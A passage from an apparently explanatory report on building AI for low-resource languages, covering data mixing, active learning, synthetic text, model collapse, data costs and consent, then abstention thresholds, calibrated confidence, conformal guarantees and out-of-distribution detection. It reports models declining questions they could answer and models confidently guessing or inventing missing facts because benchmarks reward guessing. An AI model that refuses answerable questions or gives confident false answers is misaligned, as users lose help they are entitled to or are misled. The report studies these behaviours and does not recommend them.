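tokens of fresh text, where $r_1$ is a constant fitted to the results. With $r_1=15$, chosen here for illustration, 4 passes are worth 3.7 times the original text and 20 passes are worth 11.8 times. No number of passes is worth more than 16 times.

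The 20 passes in the worked example are therefore at the top of the useful range. If the developer trained for twice as long with the same power, the model would make 40 passes and might overfit. Larger models did best with fewer passes, and the largest in the study had 805 million parameters, so 20 may be too many for a leading commercial model.

The plentiful language also contributes knowledge. In *Mix, Don't Tune*, Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) imitated a low-resource language by limiting Arabic to 200 million tokens, then trained models with and without English. Adding English improved the models' predictions of Arabic text as much as having 2 to 3 times as much Arabic would have. On school science questions in Arabic, it helped as much as having 2 to 13 times as much Arabic, and the largest model gained the most.

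The higher figure probably overstates the value of English data. The researchers machine-translated the questions from an English test, so the questions mostly tested knowledge that English text contains. Models with 600 million or more parameters predicted Arabic better when trained on 500 million tokens of Arabic alone than on 200 million tokens of Arabic plus English.

The choice of helper language matters too. Across 774 training experiments, *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) found that languages help each other more when they share a script or family. English was still among the five most helpful languages for 19 of the 30 compared. Repeating the same Hindi and Swahili text many times in training brought diminishing returns.

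### Choosing the mix

Resampling shifts training time from large languages to small ones. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters whose developers decided against resampling because they cared more about the high-resource languages. Lowering the sampling exponent from 0.7 to 0.3 improved perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, from 3.55 to 3.22 in their low-resource language, but worsened it from 7.47 to 8.42 in one of the high-resource languages.

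*Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which describes a speech recognition system for more than 1,600 languages, had the opposite priority. Without resampling, the system did by far the worst on low-resource languages. Equal shares worked best when results were compared by the amount of data available for each language, but a milder setting worked best when they were compared by source corpus. The best power therefore depends partly on which languages' errors matter most to the developer.

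In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) are sceptical of giving small languages a larger share of the training data. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 25 to 400 languages, always with 40% English. With 400 languages, the model scored 49.6% on English benchmarks when the other languages kept their natural proportions, and 42.1% when those languages were sampled in proportion to their size raised to the power of 0.3, which favours smaller ones. They argue that heavy resampling fills training with noisy text from tiny languages, and advise developers to gather and clean more text in those languages instead.

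Noise from tiny languages can't explain most of that difference, because it was almost as large with only 25 languages, all of them among the best represented in the corpus. The researchers also suggest that English benefits from large related languages such as German and French, and that resampling reduces their share. This explanation fits better. The advice to collect more text may still be right, but this comparison only weakly supports it.

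A good average can also hide losses in individual languages. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) expanded a model from 50 to 200 languages with a power of 0.3. With 1.92 times as much computation, the average over the original 50 languages recovered, but the model still did worse than before on 32 of them. With 2.32 times as much, it did at least as well as before on all 50.

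Adding languages did less harm to the original ones when the model had more capacity. The extra capacity came from "experts", alternative sub-networks of which only one processes each token, so adding them barely increases the computation per token. On average, going from 12 to 200 languages raised the prediction error on the original 12 by 0.080 in models without multiple experts and by 0.014 in models with 32. A developer with enough memory can therefore add languages with much less harm to the existing ones, although the new languages still need text.

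### Choosing what to collect

Once a developer can pay for new examples, the question is which ones to buy. Random collection wastes money, because most new examples resemble those the model already handles well. In *active learning*, the developer uses the model to choose. The simplest version is *uncertainty sampling*. From a pool $U$ of unlabelled inputs, people label the one for which the model's top answer has the lowest probability:

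$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x\in U}\left(1-\max_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\right)$$

The developer adds the new label to the training data, retrains the model and repeats the process, usually with a batch of inputs at a time. When gpt-6-luna classified the request for the time, the value in brackets was 0.02 in English, 0.48 in Swahili and 0.70 in Javanese, so people would label the Javanese request first.

Lewis and Gale introduced the method in 1994 for sorting news stories by topic. It needed up to 500 times fewer labels than random selection to reach the same quality, though savings are usually much smaller. In 2017, Shen and colleagues trained a neural network to find names of people, places and organisations in text. With active learning, it reached 99% of its full performance using 25% of the labelled data in English and 30% in Chinese.

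The inputs a model is most uncertain about aren't always useful for training. Karamcheti and colleagues tested active learning on questions about images in 2021 and found that it often did no better than random selection. It kept choosing questions the models could not learn to answer, such as those that required reading text in the image. In a low-resource language, choosing uncertain inputs could similarly select garbled pages or text in the wrong language. Lowell and colleagues found in 2019 that the chosen examples may also suit only the model that chose them, which is a serious drawback for a language whose few datasets have to serve many later models.

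Another approach is to collect where the model makes the most errors. In *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (2022), Abernethy and colleagues repeatedly draw the next example from the group $g$ with the highest current error rate:

$$g^{*}=\arg\max_g \text{err}_g$$

Among the languages listed earlier for Claude Opus 4.8, following this rule would mean collecting data for Igbo first, then for Yoruba once the new data had made the model better at Igbo than at Yoruba. This directs effort to the worst-served speakers, but it can waste money on errors that more data won't fix, such as those caused by mistranslated test questions. It also requires a test in every language, and most languages have none.

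Neither rule works well for very rare cases. If a case occurs once in 10,000 texts, someone picking texts at random would have to read about a million to find 100 examples. The model can't help much at first, because it has seen too few examples to recognise others. *Why Label When You Can Search?* (Attenberg and Provost, 2010) found that for extremely rare kinds of objectionable web page, asking people to search for examples worked far better than asking them to label the pages that active learning selected.

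Deliberate search also works for whole languages. To train *Goldfish*, a set of small models in 350 languages, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2024) merged existing collections, many from sources specific to a language. In 106 languages, they had more text than FineWeb2, a large collection that relies on software to identify the language of web pages. Much of the text missing from standard corpora may therefore already exist, and finding it takes less work than writing it.

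Searching for missing cases distorts the data. People find the cases they think to look for, and the number they find no longer indicates how common a case is. A developer who collects data this way still needs a separate random sample to measure the model's accuracy in use.

### Translated and synthetic text

When a language has too little written text, developers can generate more by machine. The most direct method is translation, which can work well. In 2025, Wang and colleagues translated a large collection of educational English web pages into nine languages and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on the translations. On reasoning tests in languages other than English, it matched or beat similar models trained on about ten times as much data. Further training that included a small amount of the translated text also produced record scores on tests in Swahili and Welsh.

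Translating English text into a language requires a translation system that already works in that language, so this option is least available for the languages with the least text. The translated corpus also takes its topics from the English text, so it could teach a model to explain photosynthesis in Swahili but would contain little about Kenyan land law.

Tibetan shows what can happen when the available text covers only a narrow range of topics. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-4B on about 95,000 pairs of Tibetan and Chinese sentences, a large portion of which described images. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches the model to reproduce the reference translation word for word, with their own method, a form of reinforcement learning that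 rewards any output with a similar meaning, provided that it is all in Tibetan.

| Result after training on translation | Ordinary fine-tuning | Rewarding similar meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with reference translations (0 to 1) | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Translations preferred by an automated judge | 59.2% | 33.5% |
| Average score on a Chinese reading test | 41.8 | 47.0 |
| Similarity of meaning in Tibetan headlines, after 1,000 headline examples | 0.55 | 0.57 |

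Ordinary fine-tuning produced better translations, but it left the model 5 points weaker at reading Chinese than the alternative did. Its advantage also disappeared on headlines, probably because part of its high translation score came from learning how this set of sentences was phrased. Zhang and colleagues consider some overfitting unavoidable with such narrow data.

The narrow data was still useful, because the model scored only 0.47 on headlines without any translation training. With both methods, it learned some Tibetan that carried over to headlines. But it can't learn medical or legal vocabulary from captions with either method, even if a gentler one preserves its existing abilities.

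### How rare forms disappear

A developer can also have a language model write text from scratch. This risks *model collapse*, in which models trained on the output of earlier models become less accurate and produce less varied text, losing rare words and constructions first.

A simple calculation shows why small languages are more exposed. Suppose that a word makes up one in every million words of a language. It occurs about 100 times in a corpus of 100 million words, but only about once in a corpus of a million. Now suppose that a model learns the word frequencies perfectly and writes a new corpus of the same size, on which the next model trains. A word that occurred once has a chance of about $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of not occurring in the new corpus. If it doesn't, no later model can learn it. The probability $q_k$ that the word has disappeared after $k$ rounds follows

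$$q_{k+1}=e^{\,q_k-1}, \qquad q_0=0$$

which gives 73% after five rounds. For the word that occurred 100 times, the probability is $0.73^{100}$, practically zero. Real models also tend to overuse common words, which speeds up the loss.

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that model collapse threatens low-resource communities first, partly for an economic reason. Generating text is cheap everywhere, while human writing online depends on money and access, so synthetic text could come to make up a larger share of the text in small languages than in English. In one theoretical model they discuss, cutting the error tenfold takes 10 times as much data if all of it is real and 100 times as much if 10% is synthetic.

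The experiment by Jarvis and colleagues is weak evidence for this. They added generated sentences to samples of real ones in several languages and measured how predictable the mixture was to GPT-2, a model from 2019. Swedish and Polish changed the most, but neither is a low-resource language. GPT-2 was trained almost entirely on English, so the result may reflect that model more than it reflects small languages. Jarvis and colleagues themselves call it preliminary.

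The calculation also assumes that synthetic text replaces the original text, but developers can keep both. In 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models did not collapse when synthetic text accumulated alongside the real text. Every word in the original corpus then stays in the training data, although its share of the total can shrink.

Keeping real text separate from synthetic text is harder on the open web, where nobody labels machine-written text. Jarvis and colleagues warn that detectors may mistake authentic but unusual language for synthetic text and remove it. Even a small collection of text with known dates and known human sources is therefore valuable for a low-resource language.

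### What a language costs

Paying people to write or translate new text is expensive. The *Goldfish* models give a rough idea of how much text a language needs. Chang and colleagues trained English versions on different amounts, and the model repeated the same few words with 5 megabytes and began to write grammatical sentences with about 100 megabytes. The table assumes a price of 10 cents a word, chosen for illustration.

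| Amount of text | Approximate number of words | Cost for one language | Cost for 2,000 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 megabytes | 800,000 | $80,000 | $160 million |
| 100 megabytes | 16 million | $1.6 million | $3.2 billion |
| 1 gigabyte | 160 million | $16 million | $32 billion |

Large technology companies could afford even the last figure, but finding enough writers may be harder. At 2,000 words a day, one person would need about 8,000 working days to write 100 megabytes in one language. Many languages have less than 5 megabytes of public text, and some have few speakers who write them.

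Most of the benefit to speakers would come from a small share of the languages. In the classification by Joshi and colleagues, classes 1 to 3 contain roughly 270 languages with 2.4 billion speakers. Class 0 contains about 2,200 languages with a billion speakers, or fewer than half a million each on average. If the goal is to reach all 3.4 billion people, the signatories could reach most of them while leaving out most of the world's languages.

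Volunteers can reduce the cost. *Africa's AI challenge* (Barker, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Togo asked its citizens to contribute texts, recordings and translations for models in the country's languages. Such appeals can work quickly. In 2018 the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media gathered about 300 hours of recorded speech in ten days.

### Consent and ownership

Te Hiku Media kept control of those recordings under a licence that requires any use to benefit Māori. This conflicts with part of the September commitment, whose signatories want data under open licences that every developer can use. The signatories also promise to protect consent and data sovereignty, meaning a community's control over its own data. But under a fully open licence, a community can't stop a company from building a product with its recordings and selling it to the people who made them.

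A restricted licence avoids this, but developers who don't want to negotiate with hundreds of communities may leave their languages out. The commitment calls for local ownership and for value to return to the communities that take part, but the signatories haven't yet decided how to do this. Consent is also hard to withdraw. A developer can delete a recording from a dataset, but removing its influence from a trained model usually means retraining the model.

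### Rare cases that remain

Collecting data works best when the gap is limited, such as the ordinary vocabulary of Swahili. It works less well for rare cases, which can be too numerous to cover. A thousand medical conditions can form 166 million combinations of three, and a team that documented 1,000 combinations a day would need 455 years to cover them all. New events also keep producing facts that no existing corpus contains.

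The Good–Turing estimate can help a developer decide when to stop collecting data. Suppose a team has collected 10,000 farming questions in Swahili, and 2,000 of them are each the only question on their topic. The estimate is that about 20% of the next questions will concern topics missing from the collection.

The share of farmers' questions that raise new topics usually falls slowly as a collection grows. In many text collections, the number of different words grows roughly with the square root of the collection's size. If farming topics follow the same pattern, the team has to quadruple its collection to halve that share. It would need 40,000 questions to reach 10%, 160,000 to reach 5% and 4 million to reach 1%.

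## The case for abstaining when confidence is low

Data collection can't cover every rare case, so a model will always receive some questions that it can't answer reliably. Advocates of abstention argue that it should respond to these with "I don't know." A farmer who gets that response to a question about a pesticide dose can ask someone else, which they would have no reason to do after a confident wrong answer.

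Declining also has a drawback, because the farmer still needs an answer. The case for abstention therefore depends on having a rule for when declining is worthwhile and a confidence score good enough to apply it.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out the rule in 1970. Suppose that a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs $c_e$ and an abstention costs a smaller amount, $c_a$. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, giving it costs $(1-p)c_e$ on average. Answering is then the better choice when

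$$(1-p)\,c_e<c_a, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>1-\frac{c_a}{c_e}$$

If a wrong dose costs a farmer $200 in lost crops and a call to an adviser costs $20, the system should answer only when its confidence is above 90%. If a wrong answer costs $25 and the call still costs $20, the threshold drops to 20%.

The rule can also be used to evaluate an existing threshold. The system described earlier declined 40 of 100 questions and would have answered 28 of those 40 (70%) correctly. Declining them was worthwhile only if an abstention did less than 30% as much harm as an error.

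To follow the rule, a system only needs to know which side of the threshold the true probability is on, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues found that the rule works poorly when the probability estimates contain large errors, and they proposed separate thresholds for different classes of input.

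### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess partly because developers optimise them for tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

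They propose deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, where $t$ is a confidence level stated in the instructions. Answering then has a positive expected score when

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t)>(1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p>t$. The penalty is 1 point for $t=0.5$, 3 points for $t=0.75$ (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for $t=0.9$. The table applies these penalties to the system's results on 100 questions. The system gets 57 right and 3 wrong with the threshold, and 85 right and 15 wrong without it.

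| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Score with abstention | Score without abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 57 | 85 |
| 1 | 50% | 54 | 70 |
| 3 | 75% | 48 | 40 |
| 9 | 90% | 30 | −50 |

Some exams for people, such as India's engineering entrance exam, also deduct marks for errors. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to include such penalties, because they expect a few separate hallucination tests to have little influence while the main benchmarks reward guessing. They also want each test to state its threshold, so that a model could adapt its behaviour to it. If the penalty is unstated, no single policy is best for every penalty the test might use.

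This argument about incentives proves that guessing maximises the usual score, but it does not measure how much of current models' guessing comes from that incentive.

### Sources of confidence scores

Developers have four main ways to get a confidence score from a language model.

| Source | Extra cost per question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Almost none | The model's token probabilities |
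| Agreement between repeated answers | Several more answers, often about ten in total | Text alone, or token probabilities for some versions |
| Confidence stated in words | A few extra tokens | Text alone |
| Probe on internal activations | Almost none, after training | The model's internal activations |

**Token probabilities.** The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer answers get lower scores. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a three-token answer scores 0.86 and a twenty-token answer scores 0.36. Averaging over the tokens corrects for length but can hide an uncertain part, such as the year in "The school opened in 1893". *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models that process images as well as text, found that the most uncertain token was a better warning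 than the average.

Token probabilities also depend on wording. A model may put nearly all its probability on Kisumu as a poet's birthplace but split it between "Kisumu" and "the city of Kisumu", so each wording looks uncertain on its own. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) explains this problem in general terms.

**Agreement between repeated answers.** *Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how far several sampled answers agree in meaning. Software puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "Born in Kisumu" implies "born in Kenya", but not the reverse, so those two go in different groups. If group $k$ has probability $q_k$, the semantic entropy is

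$$H=-\sum_k q_k\log q_k$$

Suppose that seven of ten answers mean Kisumu, two mean Nakuru and one means Mombasa. Using these shares as probabilities gives an entropy of 0.80. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give 2.30. Besides generating the ten answers, the method requires up to 90 checks of whether one answer implies another. It also misses consistent errors, because a model that repeats the same false answer ten times gets an entropy of 0.

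The developer can ask the model to **state its confidence in words**. This works with any chatbot, but the scores are often useless. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation*, 80.7% of the usable replies stated the maximum confidence, whether or not the answer was right, and larger models did not solve the problem. In a better variant, the developer asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score, but this requires access to token probabilities.

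**Probes on internal activations.** A *probe* is a small classifier that a developer trains on the numbers a model computes internally. A simple one calculates

$$c(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h(x)+b)}}$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of internal numbers and training sets $w$ and $b$. The usual training data are answers that people have marked right or wrong. A probe can also learn to predict semantic entropy from a single run of the model, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes, which avoids repeated sampling in use. Only the model's developer, or someone working with an openly released model, has the necessary access. The probe also has training data of its own, so it may be unreliable on inputs that those data barely cover.

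Among the methods that need no training, agreement between answers usually ranks them best. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, compared several scores on eight datasets, using small and medium-sized open models. On trivia questions, agreement had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for a score based on token probabilities. Agreement was the best score on every dataset except one that involved extracting structured data. Semantic entropy was close to chance on most datasets, but Kotte grouped answers only when their wording matched exactly, which removes the method's main advantage.

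### Turning a score into a guarantee

A confidence threshold of 0.9 does not ensure 90% accuracy, since the scores may be badly calibrated. *Risk-control* methods avoid this problem by using the scores only to rank answers and setting the threshold with labelled questions held out from training.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a typical procedure. The developer runs the model on the labelled questions and, for each possible threshold, counts the $n$ questions it would answer and the $k$ errors among them. The observed error rate $k/n$ could be low by luck, so the developer calculates an upper limit $U$, called the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is the error rate at which $k$ or fewer errors would occur with a probability of only $\delta$:

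$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}U^i(1-U)^{n-i}=\delta$$

The developer then picks the threshold with the highest answer rate among those whose limit is within the target. If none qualifies, the developer cannot certify that target from the data.

With no errors, the formula reduces to $(1-U)^n=\delta$. To certify an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence, the developer needs

$$0.95^n\le 0.05, \qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95}\approx 58.4$$

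The minimum is therefore 59 answered questions without an error. Each error raises the number required.

| Errors among the answered questions | Answered questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 3 | 153 |

Only answered questions count, so a system that declines half its inputs needs about 118 labelled questions to reach 59. Most developers will need more than the minimum, because a system with a true error rate of 3% meets the target but has only a 17% chance of answering 59 questions without an error.

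Trying several thresholds also raises the requirement, since one may pass by luck. Splitting the 5% risk of a false certificate equally among 20 thresholds raises the minimum from 59 to 117. The developer can avoid splitting the risk by testing the thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stopping at the first failure.

Dong and Shinnou tested seven older open models, using semantic entropy as the score. The table shows results for four of them on trivia questions, averaged over the random data splits where the method found a threshold.

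| Model | Error rate without abstention | Answer rate, 5% target | Answer rate, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 62% | 99.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 39% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 24% | 52% |

For the smallest model, the method found no threshold for the 5% target in 34 of 100 splits.

The guarantee covers only what the grading counts as an error. Dong and Shinnou accepted any answer similar enough to the reference answer. Kotte required an exact match on the same trivia dataset, and the average error rate was 44% across five models, including the three Qwen models in the table. The true rates probably lie in between, because exact matching rejects some correct answers and similarity matching accepts some wrong ones.

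*Conformal prediction* gives a different guarantee. Suppose a developer has 99 labelled questions and records the probability the model gave each correct answer. For a new question, the system lists every answer whose probability is at least the fifth-lowest of those 99. The list includes the correct answer at least 95% of the time, because the correct answer's probability is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99.

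If a system answers only when its list contains a single option, its selective error could exceed 5%. If 50 of 100 questions have single-option lists, all five misses could be among those 50, an error rate of 10%. Kotte studied *conformal risk control*, which instead sets the threshold to limit the error rate among the answers given.

No method can avoid a certain minimum of abstention. Let $\mu$ be the error rate without abstention, $\alpha$ the target and $a$ the answer rate. The model's errors are at most $\alpha a$ among the questions it answers, plus all $1-a$ of those it declines. So $\mu\le\alpha a+(1-a)$, which gives

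$$1-a\ge\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

A system that gets 15% of questions wrong must decline at least 10.5% of them to reduce the error rate on the questions it answers to 5%. The example system declined 40%, mostly because its confidence scores ranked many correct answers below wrong ones. Kotte found that models were wrong on 80% of one set of search questions, so even a system with perfect confidence scores would have to decline 78% of that set to reach a 10% error rate.

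### When the guarantee fails

These guarantees assume that the labelled questions and the later ones are *exchangeable*, meaning roughly that they come from the same source and could have arrived in any order. An error rate certified on English questions therefore does not cover Swahili ones. The certified rate is also an average, so a 5% rate overall could still include a 50% rate on a rare kind of question that makes up a tenth of the answers.

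*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) gives a limit on the damage when the inputs change. If a fixed threshold keeps the expected loss within $\alpha$ on inputs from $P$, then on inputs from $Q$

$$E_Q[\text{loss}]\le\alpha+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

Here $\mathrm{TV}$, the *total variation distance*, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same set of cases. If a mix of questions that was all English becomes 10% Swahili, a limit of 5% rises to 15%. If all the questions are in Swahili, the distance is 1 and the limit is above 100%, so it rules nothing out.

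When Kotte set thresholds for a 10% error rate on one dataset and applied them to another, the models exceeded that rate in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold during use did not reduce that number. A monitor that received the correct answer to every question, including those the system declined, kept the error rate within the target in all 16 cases. Few real services have that information, and Kotte proves that feedback only on the questions a system answers cannot guarantee that it meets the target when the data can change arbitrarily.

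A better confidence score reduces the number of failures. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested small models that choose among fixed options, in settings with new topics, new categories or altered options. With a 10% target, thresholds on the model's top probability failed in 5 to 15 of 27 tests, depending on the model, while a score learned from several signals failed in 3 to 5. They state that no guarantee is possible for changes the developer has not seen.

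The remedy is to label questions from the new source and use them to set the threshold again. This is a practical advantage of abstention, because labelling a few hundred questions takes far less work than collecting the millions of words needed to train a model. But someone first has to notice that the inputs have changed.

### How well current models abstain in English

Models can also decline to answer without an external threshold. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions rest on a false premise or have no known answer. Others leave out necessary information, such as a dog's weight when the question is how much medicine to give it at a stated dose per kilogram.

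The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declined to answer. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had similar average recall, so greater size hardly helped. An automated judge decided which replies counted as abstentions. It agreed with people 88% of the time, so small differences between models are unreliable.

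AbstentionBench is an imperfect measure of abstention on rare facts, because it mostly tests whether a model detects a flaw in the question. A question about when a village school was founded has no flaw, so the model has to detect that it lacks the answer. The tested models, such as GPT-4o and o1, are also old now.

In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models on obscure material, using 194 multiple-choice questions based on research papers about the Arctic. Each question included an option to abstain. They then replaced each correct answer with another wrong one and asked again. The table shows six of the models, with accuracy estimated from the paper's overall scores.

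| Model | Abstained, correct option present | Accuracy when it answered, correct option present | Abstained, correct option removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | about 92% | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | about 59% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | about 68% | 47.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | about 70% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | about 59% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | about 58% | 2.1% |

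Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false when the correct option is present, which is too harsh because abstaining is reasonable when a model can't answer reliably. Astra answered only 37% of these questions but got about nine in ten of them right, while Sol answered nearly all and got about four in ten wrong. On an ordinary test, which doesn't penalize errors, Sol would score about 58 points per 100 questions and Astra 34. If each error lost a point, Astra would lead by about 31 to 16.

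A model that abstains often isn't always more accurate on the questions it answers. Sonnet 5 declined almost half of the questions, yet its accuracy on the rest was no better than that of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which declined few. Either Sonnet 5 had less knowledge of the Arctic, or it often declined questions it would have answered correctly.

The results were worse when the correct option was removed. Abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average across the eight models. Astra's wrong answers rose from about 3% of questions to 26%, so when the answer it would have chosen was missing, it usually picked a false one. The questions also have limits, because language models wrote and checked them and no Arctic expert reviewed them.

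### Training for and against abstention

Some common training methods make models less likely to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that abstention was 24% lower on average after reasoning training. It fell even on mathematics and science questions, where the training had made answers more accurate. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite final answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information.

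They also followed one family of models through its stages of training. Training on example answers and people's preferences mostly increased abstention, though not on questions with missing context. Reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers then reduced it. This fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues, since the models were rewarded for correct answers but not for admitting uncertainty.

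The effect depends partly on the prompt. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics, first with example solutions and then with reinforcement learning. When the prompt told the model to abstain where appropriate, its recall on AbstentionBench fell from 60% to 50% after training. Without that instruction, recall rose from 39% to 45%.

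Li and colleagues then added a stage before the same mathematics training. In this stage, the model learned to judge which of two solutions had the more trustworthy reasoning, using about 70,000 comparisons labelled by a larger model. Compared with the standard method, the F1 score for abstention, which combines recall with the share of abstentions that were appropriate, rose by 5.6 points. The average mathematics score also rose, by 2.2 points, so better abstention did not require less accurate answers.

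Other methods train models directly to abstain. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to answer "I don't know". In *SelectLLM*, Mao, Durand and colleagues (2026) fine-tune models to balance how often they answer against how often they are wrong, and report better abstention with high accuracy on trivia, common-sense and medical questions. Li and colleagues warn that direct training can teach a model to refuse in familiar situations without teaching it to judge its own reasoning. That would be a serious weakness in rare cases, which are unfamiliar by definition.

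*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that training on a single example is enough to change when a reasoning model abstains. Such training takes little compute, but if one example can have this effect, developers should measure abstention again after every update, even a small one.

### Abstention caused by the prompt

A model may decline to answer because of how the question is asked. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models logic questions whose correct answer was always "true" or "false". When they added "unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "unknown" with an unrelated word such as "cerulean" had nearly the same effect. One model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

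The researchers then removed the extra option and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained. The models answered about 66% of them correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Yet when prompted to explain why they had abstained, they attributed it to the question at least 94.6% of the time and seldom to their own ability.

Ling and colleagues conclude that much of this abstention does not reflect genuine uncertainty, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. The models' accuracy was about 79% on all the questions and 66% on those they had abstained on, so they had abstained on harder questions than average. If they either knew an answer or guessed at random, they knew only about a third of the answers to these harder questions. Under Chow's rule, abstaining on them would be right whenever an abstention is less than about a third as bad as an error.

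The experiment does show that an extra option can change how readily a model abstains. The effect was small on questions that already had four options, so it probably explains little of the abstention on the Arctic questions. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a system prompt describing when to abstain increased abstention without many more inappropriate refusals. An error rate certified with one prompt may therefore not hold after a developer rewords the instructions, even if the users and their questions stay the same.

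## The case for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and its critics

A confidence threshold can't stop errors that a model makes with high confidence, and a model may give its answer a high probability even when the input is far from anything in its training data. Some researchers therefore want systems to check the input as well as the answer. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) argues that even the largest models are still limited by their training data, and that rare cases or a change of subject can lead to overconfident errors.

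Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) report in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* that a model trained to summarise BBC articles often produced the sentence "All images are copyrighted" when given CNN articles. A check on the input could have flagged the CNN articles as unfamiliar and withheld the summaries.

Such a check is called *OOD detection*. Software scores each input and flags those whose scores fall on the wrong side of a threshold. Developers usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. The share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass is the *miss rate*, which papers call FPR95. AUROC here is the probability that the detector scores a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one.

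### Four common scores

A classifier first computes a number $g_c(x)$, called a *logit*, for each possible class $c$, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The oldest and simplest score in deep learning, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016, is the *maximum softmax probability*:

$$s_{\text{max}}(x)=\max_c \frac{e^{g_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{g_k(x)}}$$

This number also serves as a confidence score for abstention. Using it to detect unfamiliar inputs assumes that a model will be unsure how to classify them.

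The conversion to probabilities discards the overall size of the logits. The *energy* score, from 2020, keeps it:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_c e^{g_c(x)}$$

Lower energy indicates a more familiar input. Suppose one input has logits of 10, 0 and 0, and another has 3, −7 and −7. The top class gets a probability of 99.99% in both cases, but the energies are about −10 and −3, so the second input looks less familiar.

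The *Mahalanobis distance* uses the model's features $z(x)$, the internal numbers from which it computes the logits. For each class, the developer records the average features $\mu_c$ of the training examples and a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how the features usually vary. The score is the distance to the nearest class:

$$d^2(x)=\min_c\,(z(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix gives more weight to unusual deviations. If two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a one-unit deviation in the first adds 1 to the squared distance, while a one-unit deviation in the second adds 100.

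*Perplexity* applies directly to text. For a sequence of $T$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

Perplexity equals 2 if every token has a probability of 0.5, and 20 if every token has a probability of 0.05. A developer can compute it for the user's prompt, to measure how unusual the prompt is, or for the model's reply.

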